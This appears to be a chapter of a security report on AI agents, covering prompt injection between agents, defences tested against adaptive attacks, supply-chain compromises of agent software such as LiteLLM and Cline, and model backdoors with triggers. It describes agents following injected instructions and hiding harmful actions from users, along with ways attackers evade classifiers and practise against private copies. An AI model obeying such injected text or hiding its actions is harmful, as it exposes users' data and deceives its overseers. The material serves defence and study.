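Injected instructions can also spread between agents, because one agent's output is another agent's input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board. Messages on the board urged visiting agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol don't estimate how often it happens in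 ordinary use. Astra's result in one artificial setting also doesn't show that it would resist a message from an agent it normally works with.

### Four ways to strengthen the model

One way developers have tried to make up for the missing boundary is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text, typically with the developer's instructions above the user's and both above retrieved content. They train the model on examples in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. This works best when the conflict is obvious. An injected line that adds a recipient to an email the user requested may not seem to contradict any higher-ranked instruction.

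OpenAI's models show this kind of gap. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra, Cross gives failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The direct and indirect tests use different attacks, so the type of injection may not explain the whole difference. Still, the indirect figure is more relevant to an operator whose agent reads outside email.

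Marking takes less work because it changes only the prompt. In Spotlighting, the developer uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Both methods still depend on how reliably the model follows the markers or the reminder.

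Developers can also train a model on examples of injection and reward it for continuing the original task. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are published versions of this approach. The model may learn to recognise the examples without learning the general rule, especially if many of them are similar. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may only repeat the same attack.

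A classifier is a separate model that checks the agent's inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of an attack, so an operator can add one without changing the main model. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate messages. Text that fools the main model may also fool the classifier.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most of these methods held attackers to a success rate close to 0% in their inventors' own tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, suspected that the tests were too easy. Many evaluations reused fixed lists of known attacks, and others ran generic search programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

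Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences with four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's internal calculations to adjust the attack text. The second was a language model trained on feedback from its own attempts. The third was a search program that kept the most promising texts and used a language model to vary them. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work and allowed it ample computing power. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules.

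| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added or repeated instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; up to 98% for RPO |
| Training on attack examples | StruQ, Meta SecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% for Meta SecAlign; every case tested for the other two |
| Classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard; over 90% for the other three |
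| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The defenses' scores on fixed attacks had predicted almost nothing about how they would perform against adaptive ones. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, and the reported rate for Meta SecAlign was 2%. The hidden checks also offered little protection, since the search program beat MELON in most cases without knowing how it worked.

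Many of the texts that got past the classifiers contained nothing obviously harmful and read like routine office messages. A classifier strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many real ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search program succeeded in 69%. A developer who tests only with automated attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that a determined person would find.

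These results don't show how often an ordinary attack would succeed. The search program eventually found a working text in 95% of cases, but often after many failures. It could also see the classifiers' confidence scores, which a real attacker usually can't. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence would hold against a well-resourced opponent, and didn't measure the resources an attack would need. They also didn't use the same benchmark for every defence, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

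### Training against an opponent that keeps learning

Nasr and colleagues saw some promise in training. Research on image recognition had shown that a model gains meaningful resistance when developers generate new attacks against it throughout training, though only to the kinds of attack they generate. StruQ and Meta SecAlign instead relied on examples prepared in advance.

OpenAI has since applied the more demanding method on a large scale. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, trains alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders earn one when they both resist the attack and complete their original tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). If defenders were rewarded only for resisting, they could score perfectly by refusing to do anything.

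OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train its commercial models. In its own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-Red also generated the attacks in these tests, so Astra may have done well partly because it had trained against similar attacks.

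Greater general ability alone doesn't seem to make a model resist injection. Dziemian and colleagues compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to injection, and found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer's training methods appeared to matter more. This supports the view that developers can teach resistance, and it means operators can't assume the most capable model is the safest.

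### Success rates in recent tests

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition in late 2025 and, after removing duplicates, counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely have this information.

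In most scenarios, though, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 hid it in about a quarter of the attempts where it took the harmful action. The headline rates therefore understate how often the agents took the harmful action, although they are suitable for studying covert compromise.

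Tests from 2026 vary widely:

| System and date | Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Coding, tools and computer use | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
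| Dots, September | Email | 2,638 in 100 series | Rules on when to ask the user | 0% |

VentureBeat reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but did badly when it operated a graphical interface. A buyer who knew only the coding result would seriously underestimate the risk of letting the model use a web browser.

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0%. The test used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan, a security company, had selected from competitions earlier in 2026. They were stronger than a random sample, but nobody had adapted them to Astra. That makes this a fixed test by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, and someone attacking Astra directly might succeed more often.

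OpenAI came closer to an adaptive test with dots, its always-on agents built on Astra. In 100 series of attempts, GPT-Red revised a malicious email after seeing how the agent had responded. GPT-Red had details of the agent's tools and its rules on when to ask the user for confirmation, but it never succeeded. OpenAI also sent 16,600 malicious emails among 33,400 harmless ones, again without a successful attack. Zero successes in 100 series is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per series. Each revised email went to a fresh copy of the agent that hadn't seen the earlier ones, so the adaptive test couldn't reveal harm that builds up in memory.

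Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. According to OpenAI, the remaining attacks typically needed extensive preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several services.

Results from outside testers are less clear. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider. As an AI security company, PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its tasks resemble real deployments more closely than tests with a single inbox do. Gray Swan held its competition six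 times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan has also organised a bug bounty in which participants attack the agent software that companies use, which could reveal faults that tests of the model alone would miss.

### What a low success rate is worth

Even if each attempt is unlikely to work, an attacker who can try many times may well succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If developers cut the success rate per attempt to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%. Some agents read thousands of outside messages and pages a day, so an attacker may have far more than 100 opportunities.

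Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If attempts were independent, 20 would have succeeded about 98% of the time, and 200 would have made success almost certain. Real attempts aren't independent, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty, so attacks succeed quickly in some and fail repeatedly in others.

Claude Opus 4.5's results in the competition fit this explanation. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it across 37 scenarios. If they had spread those attempts evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13. The comparison is rough because participants chose where to spend their effort.

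Attackers also learn from their results, so later attempts are more dangerous than the simple calculation suggests. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. The 0.5% rate mainly measures how hard it was to find a working attack. Once someone has found one, the chance that it works on the next victim may be closer to even.

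Defenders reply that a lower success rate still helps, because attacks take more effort and monitors have more failed attempts to notice. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each failed attempt and the attacker must stop when caught. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the attacker succeeds before being caught about 17% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, this falls to about 2%. In OpenAI's test of dots, the agents commonly flagged suspicious requests, withheld the action and told the user, which offers some support for the assumption that failures leave traces.

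The defenders' argument is weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can buy access to many commercial models and test attacks on a private copy of an agent, where the victim's monitors can't detect the tests. The copy will be imperfect because the attacker still has to guess the victim's tools, stored memories and confirmation rules. Better training should therefore be more effective against attackers who send the same text to many agents and know little about any of them than against those who have studied one valuable target.

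For that reason, Dziemian and colleagues recommend limits outside the model as well as better training. CaMeL, for example, tracks where data came from and enforces rules in ordinary code. Such limits can still hold after an attack has fooled the model.

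## How do packages, plug-ins and suppliers become a way in, and what checks help?

Software enforces the limits outside the model, and the agent's owner usually writes only a small part of that software. The rest comes from public registries, commercial suppliers and volunteers, and some of it updates without anyone in the organisation approving the change. An attacker who controls one of these components can often take the agent's credentials without fooling the model.

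### What an agent depends on

The table lists the outside components that a typical agent needs.

| Component | What it does for the agent | What a hostile version could reach or change |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Hold the weights, any adapters and the code that loads them | The agent's decisions, and the computer that loads the files |
| Framework | Supplies a ready-made loop for planning and calling tools | Everything the agent's program can read |
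| Other packages | Do smaller jobs, such as reading PDF files | Usually the same, because they run inside the same program |
| Gateway | Passes requests to model providers and stores the keys for them | The keys, and all text that travels between the agent and the model |
| Skills | Give the agent instructions, often with code | The agent's behaviour, and anything the code can reach |
| MCP servers | Offer tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard | Data the agent sends to the tool, and text the tool returns |
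| Build pipeline | Turns source code into a finished release | Every later release, and the credentials for publishing it |
| Connected services | Hold mail, files or customer records | Any data the customer has allowed the service to read |

Some of these components, such as remote MCP servers and connected services, never reach the owner's computer. Their suppliers can change them at any time, and the owner has no file to inspect.

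Packages also depend on other packages, so an owner can run one without having chosen it. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, lets a program call more than 100 models through one interface. Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on it, as Willison (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Hack*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists agent frameworks and MCP servers among the software that may have installed it as a dependency.

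### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let companies connect it to Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act on another without a password. In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to export data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers dated the thefts to 8–18 August and estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

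The attackers sent Salesforce valid tokens that belonged to an application its customers had approved. The victims had not installed anything malicious. The attackers also searched the exported records for cloud keys and passwords that people had pasted into support cases, which could enable further thefts.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. A customer could have reduced the loss by letting Drift read only the records it needed, or by accepting its tokens only from Salesloft's network addresses.

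### Cline, February 2026

Cline is a coding agent that developers can install from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to upload an unauthorised version of its command-line tool. Cline still worked normally, but the installer also added a second agent that users hadn't asked for, OpenClaw, which is the always-on agent that Maloyan and Namiot studied. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times. Because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, a malware scanner was unlikely to flag it.

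Eight days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had published details of a weakness in Cline's development process. Cline used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and an outsider could hijack that agent through the text of a report and work towards Cline's publishing credentials. Prompt injection against a supplier can therefore become a supply-chain attack on its customers. Cline quickly removed the sorting agent but deleted the wrong token when revoking credentials. It later revoked the right one and moved to short-lived publishing credentials.

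### LiteLLM, March 2026

The attackers who first compromised LiteLLM got in through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy without specifying a fixed version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that a compromised version ran during a scan. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, so the scanner could read them.

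On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and its public source code stayed clean. The malicious versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from each machine and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads and a period of 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the registry blocks further downloads. PyPI runs the registry and breaks its response into stages, so its figures are probably the most reliable. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly.

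FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes an attack that its team was the first to report to the registry. A public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page was less effective than that report, because the owner's account closed the warning as "not planned" and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the owner's account. Anyone who finds a malicious release should therefore report it to the registry as well as to the supplier, whose accounts the attacker may control.

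The attack did not affect customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the software with everything it needs to run. LiteLLM had fixed the version of each component in that image. After the attack, the company replaced its credentials, separated the stages of its pipeline and began signing its images. It also compared its recent releases with the public source code and found that they matched.

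### Projects and skills that turn hostile, June and August 2026

In June, attackers put credential-stealing code into Microsoft's own public GitHub projects, 73 of them according to The Hacker News (2026). Researchers cited in 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* found that the code ran when a developer opened an affected project in an AI coding tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Opening a project with a coding agent can therefore be enough to run its code, although developers usually think of opening a project as reading it and of installing a package as the risky step. Microsoft took repositories offline while it investigated and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected content.

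Skills carry a similar risk. In August, cloned skills that had at first been harmless turned malicious. A one-time count, such as Koi.ai's of the ClawHub marketplace, can miss skills that change later. An agent that fetches updates automatically receives the changed version without the user making a new decision. Users can avoid this by keeping a private copy of the version they reviewed.

The clones exploited people's trust in the original skill and in an earlier review. Marketplaces could treat each update as a new submission, and users could check whether a skill comes from its original author.

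### LiteLLM, October 2026

The second LiteLLM attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when someone at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system that ran coding agents. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, report that staff quickly noticed, removed the file from view and identified the key as one they needed to revoke, but did not revoke it.

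An attacker used the key on 10 October. The Agent Platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes, which requires little access. But the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, carried the owner's full access, and worked without two-factor authentication. The company had given its agents far more access than their task required, and the attacker gained all of it without having to influence any model.

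The attacker then used the owner's access to steal two engineers' tokens. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker deleted the records of that activity within minutes. The malicious release came eleven days later.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release system build from a repository whose name differed from the real one's by a single hyphen. The project's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to override them. A release also needed approval, which normally came from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule that week to publish more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with the other.

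LiteLLM could have cut off this route by revoking the key or by giving the Agent Platform a token that could only propose changes. Continuing to require the office device would have helped less because, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge, the owner's token could have removed that rule too, although doing so would have left a more noticeable record.

The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported it at 12:06, LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The Docker images remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Wiz, a cloud security firm, counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen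 Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens. In November it also changed how it signs releases.

### Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026

Microsoft Agent Framework is a toolkit for building agents and multi-agent systems. On 17 November attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI. They uploaded the first at 20:35 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:06, according to *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the security firm StepSecurity. The attackers uploaded the second two minutes later, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:16.

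Every time Python started in the affected environment, both versions looked for credentials, especially those for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They did this even if no program used the framework. Uninstalling the package would not have protected any credentials it had already sent.

The short exposure kept the number of victims low. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report for Wiz, puts the package's normal traffic at about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly four a minute. At that rate, people would have downloaded the two versions about 160 times in the 39 minutes they were available. The attackers sent the stolen data to a free public service that stores a limited number of messages, and Wiz confirmed that the service had captured at most 50. But each message could contain several working credentials, some of which could give access to the victim's own build pipeline.

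KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted on 22 November that Microsoft had not explained how the hijack happened. But the first malicious version had no matching release in Microsoft's public repository and lacked one of the two files that normally accompany a release. Wiz took this as a sign that someone had built it elsewhere and uploaded it directly, as in LiteLLM's March attack.

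### Theft and altered behaviour

Most of these attackers stole credentials and left the agent's decisions alone. An agent built on the malicious Agent Framework could have answered every question correctly while its credentials were sent to the attacker. By the definition used here, that isn't yet a covert compromise of the agent, because the attacker has gained its access but no influence over what it does. After a theft, the owner has to replace every credential the software could read. If the agent's behaviour was changed, the owner also has to review what it did and decide which of its outputs to discard.

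LiteLLM's October release could have supported both kinds of attack. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes a second component that checked every hour for more code to run. A gateway like LiteLLM carries all the text between an agent and its model, so that code could have altered a request or a reply. The published accounts report stolen credentials but no altered replies. Replacing credentials still wouldn't have been enough for an owner who installed the release, because the attacker might have added something else to the machine.

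Stolen credentials can also give an attacker influence later. Someone who steals an agent's password for a shared drive can edit the documents it reads, and someone who steals a supplier's publishing token can send malicious updates to other organisations. PyPI describes this as a cycle in which credentials stolen from one group of victims let the attackers compromise the next package.

### Fixed versions and delayed updates

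Version pinning means telling an installer to use one exact version of a package, so that new releases aren't installed automatically. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each package's version and a digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the package file's contents. If anyone alters the package file, its digest no longer matches the recorded one and the installer rejects it.

PyPI's figures from March suggest how many users would have benefited. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 over the 2 hours and 32 minutes of exposure. The malicious versions had about 119,000 downloads, 46 per cent of that number. PyPI concluded that between 40 and 50 per cent of installs took the latest version.

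Hnyk found that 88 per cent of the packages that depended on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. Developers of shared packages often allow a range of versions on purpose, so that their package works alongside others. The developer of the finished application is in a better position to pin every dependency to an exact version, and can use a lock file to include indirect dependencies.

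Pinning a Docker image by its digest fixes the exact version a customer gets, whereas the supplier can move a label such as "latest" to a different file. In October, several of LiteLLM's general Docker labels pointed to the malicious image until the company redirected them. A customer who chose Docker because the official image had been safe in March would have been exposed through those labels, unless they had pinned that earlier image by its digest.

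Pinning a package to an old version also keeps that version's flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a later verified release. It later disclosed a serious flaw in how its gateway checked keys, which affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so anyone who had pinned 1.82.6 in March and never updated avoided the malware but still had this flaw.

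Waiting before updating, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, avoids some of this problem. The installer ignores any version younger than a set age, such as three days. All the malicious package releases described here disappeared from their registries within hours, so a three-day delay would have stopped them all. It also takes little effort, since a developer can set it once for a whole machine.

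Security firms scan new packages without waiting for ordinary users to install them, and one firm reported LiteLLM's October release in under half an hour. Still, if everyone waited to install new releases, fewer people would be left to discover a malicious one. A more serious limit is that attackers can also wait. The XZ backdoor was public for about five weeks before Freund found it, and the cloned skills were harmless at first. The recent cases may make detection look faster than it is, because nobody can count the malicious releases that remain undiscovered.

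Urgent security fixes need an exception to the delay, because attackers can study a published fix to learn how to exploit the original flaw. PyPI notes that two common update tools skip the delay for security updates by default. LiteLLM now plans to give customers fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them, reasoning that AI agents can help attackers quickly turn a public fix into an attack. Customers who accept these early fixes must rely more on the supplier, because fewer outsiders will have examined them.

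### Approved registries and bills of materials

An organisation can run its own registry and let agents install packages only from there. It can then delay new releases, scan files and remove bad versions in one place. This also prevents an agent from installing a package just because a web page recommended it. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, far more than anyone could review closely, whereas one organisation may need only a few hundred packages in total.

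The benefit depends on the organisation reviewing package versions as well as names. Many approved lists would have included Microsoft and LiteLLM, but an internal registry that automatically copied their newest releases would have delivered the malicious ones too, and might have kept them after PyPI removed the originals.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, including those brought in by other components. It lets an owner find affected systems quickly, though it doesn't stop an attack. After the March attack, LiteLLM published programs, contributed by users, that searched the logs of old build jobs for the two malicious versions. An organisation with an accurate list for each build could have searched those lists instead.

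The list must record the version that each build installed. An entry for "LiteLLM, any version" wouldn't have helped in March. An agent's list should also cover skills, MCP servers and model files, including adapters, since ordinary lists of code packages may leave these out. Connected services need a separate inventory of which supplier holds which token. Drift's customers needed this inventory because the stolen tokens gave access to data in Salesforce, not to software on their own machines.

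### Checking where a release came from

LiteLLM began digitally signing its Docker images after the March attack so that customers could reject images uploaded with stolen registry credentials.

Build provenance is a record of how a file was built, including the source code and the build system. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework that grades this record. At its first build level, the supplier provides a record. At the second, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, which makes it harder to forge. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the steps the developer controls.

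Suppliers can also replace long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a project's maintainers specify which build process may publish its releases, and the registry issues that process a credential that soon expires. A thief who copies the credential has little time to use it, and nobody has to remember to revoke it. The two tokens that attackers used against Cline's users and, in March, LiteLLM's customers would have been much less useful if they had been short-lived.

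Malware that runs inside the build process can still misuse a short-lived credential before it expires. The second malicious version of Agent Framework requested short-lived identity tokens from GitHub's build service. Some organisations' Azure accounts would grant access in exchange for these tokens, so the attack didn't require a stored password. Separating the publishing step from scans and tests, as LiteLLM did after March, reduces this risk because a compromised scanner can no longer request the publisher's credential.

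Model signing applies digital signatures to a model's files. A customer can then confirm that the weights are the ones the publisher released, provided the signature also covers any adapters and loading code. None of the incidents described here involved altered weights, so they offer no evidence of how well signing works. A valid signature also doesn't rule out a backdoor in the publisher's training data or in the model itself.

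The table shows whether each check would have protected a customer who already had it in place. "After" means the check would have helped only to find affected systems.

| Check | Drift | Cline | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Cloned skills | Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by digest | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Three-day delay | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
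| Approved registry | No | If it reviews updates | If it reviews updates | If it reviews updates | If it reviews updates | If it reviews updates |
| Bill of materials | No | After | After | After | After, if it lists skills | After |
| Required signature | No | Probably | Probably | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Required build provenance | No | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Possibly | Probably |
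| Short-lived publishing credentials | No | Probably | Probably | No | No | Unknown |
| Model signing | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The entries for signatures and provenance assume that the supplier already provided them and that the customer's installer rejected any release without them, which many installers don't do. The entries for Cline, LiteLLM in March and Agent Framework are marked "probably" because there is evidence that the attackers uploaded files from outside the normal build process. For cloned skills, a signature would help only a customer who checked whether it belonged to the original author.

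As Drift's column shows, these checks do little for a hosted service. Drift's customers had no release to pin or delay, and the tokens were genuine, so there was no forgery to detect. The customers depended on Salesloft's security and on the limits they had placed on the connection.

### Why LiteLLM's signature failed in October

In March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, but in October the attacker used it. LiteLLM acknowledged that the pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A customer who checked the signature on a malicious Docker image would have found it valid, because the image did come from LiteLLM's release process, which the attacker was operating. SolarWinds' customers also received malicious updates with valid signatures in 2020.

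Short-lived credentials couldn't help either, because the registry trusted this pipeline by design. As part of its response, LiteLLM removed the registries' trusted links to its GitHub organisation on 21 October so that nobody could publish through them.

The release process ran in LiteLLM's genuine repository but fetched source code from the lookalike repository. Checking only that LiteLLM's process had built the file would therefore not have revealed the attack. A provenance record might have revealed it if the record also named the source repository and the customer's software compared that name exactly with the correct one. A person reading the record could easily have missed the extra hyphen in the lookalike's name.

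LiteLLM moved to keyless signing in November. The signing system now confirms the identity of the build process each time and issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, so LiteLLM no longer stores a key that someone could steal. This is an improvement, but it wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker didn't need to take the key out of the pipeline.

A customer can get stronger evidence by rebuilding a release from the public source code and comparing the result with the published release, much as Wheeler did with compilers. This works only if the build gives the same output every time. A simpler comparison of the published files with the public repository would have exposed the March versions and the first Agent Framework version, and probably the October one. But the customer has to make the comparison before installing the release. Few organisations have the staff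 to do this for every package, so it makes most sense for components that hold many credentials, such as a gateway.

On the supplier's side, LiteLLM's approval rules stopped the attacker until the attacker used the owner's token to override them. Requiring two approvals gives little protection if one person can cancel the requirement or one thief can use both approvers' identities. Requiring each approver to touch a hardware device would make stolen tokens less useful, provided no single account can turn the requirement off.

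### Harmful instructions in plain language

Security scanners look for known malware and for suspicious operations in code, such as reading a password file and sending it to an unfamiliar address. This approach is suited to detecting the credential-stealing malware used in most of these incidents. But a skill can cause harm without any malicious code, because the agent treats the skill's text as instructions and already has the tools to carry them out.

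Suppose a skill for handling invoices tells the agent to send a copy of each one to an outside accountant. This could be normal procedure or theft, depending on who owns the address and whether the company agreed. The instructions may be identical in both cases, so scanning the file alone can't distinguish them.

A second language model can read the skill and flag instructions that don't fit its description. This would catch some careless attacks, such as a weather skill that asks for passwords. But attackers can write text that misleads the reviewing model, and the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested failed against attackers who adapted to them. A person may do better on a short skill, but long instructions and frequent updates soon make human review impractical.

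The agent may also follow instructions that are not in the reviewed file. If a skill tells the agent to consult a web page for current instructions, the skill's author can change the page later without invalidating the skill's digest or signature. A remote MCP server raises the same problem, because it sends the agent a description of each tool and can revise that description after the customer has approved it. The harness can store the approved description and stop for a new review when it changes. This would catch a revised description, but not a tool that keeps the same description and starts returning different results.

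## Can a model carry hidden behaviour, and can anyone find it?

A model with a valid signature may still contain planted behaviour that the customer, and perhaps the developer, does not know about. Nobody can read weights like source code, so defenders have to look for such behaviour indirectly.

### What a model backdoor is

A model backdoor stays dormant until an input contains its trigger, which may be a fixed phrase, a style of writing or a topic. Call the clean model f, the backdoored model g, and the set of inputs that contain the trigger T. Then:

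- g(x) ≈ f(x) for inputs x outside T
- g(x) = the attacker's chosen behaviour for inputs x in T

Ordinary testing seldom reaches T. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from normal use, where a share p of inputs falls in T. The chance that all n miss T is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, 10,000 tests will all miss T about 99% of the time, and the tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. An attacker can make p even smaller by choosing a trigger that people never write by accident.

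An attacker who knows the trigger can send it on purpose, so they don't face these odds. If an agent reads outside email, one message may be enough. The message needn't contain any instructions, so a prompt-injection classifier may not flag it.

Even a backdoored model can act only through the harness, as Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, so the agent's permissions limit the damage here too.

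### Where a backdoor could enter

A developer first trains a model on a large body of general text (pretraining), then fine-tunes it on selected examples of the behaviour they want. An attacker could interfere at either stage or later.

| Stage | Who could interfere | What a defender could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can edit web pages that the developer collects | The documents, though there are far too many for people to read |
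| Fine-tuning data | Contractors and other suppliers of examples | The examples, which are fewer |
| Training process | An employee, or an intruder with an employee's access | Records of who changed the code, data or settings |
| Finished weights | Someone who alters the files before the customer receives them | Differences from a trusted copy, if one exists |

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) lists a foreign power, an employee and a misaligned AI system among the possible attackers. An employee of the developer has the most options, and may know which checks the finished model must pass. Customers usually see only the finished weights, or just the model's answers if they use it over the internet.

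### Safety training and "Sleeper Agents"

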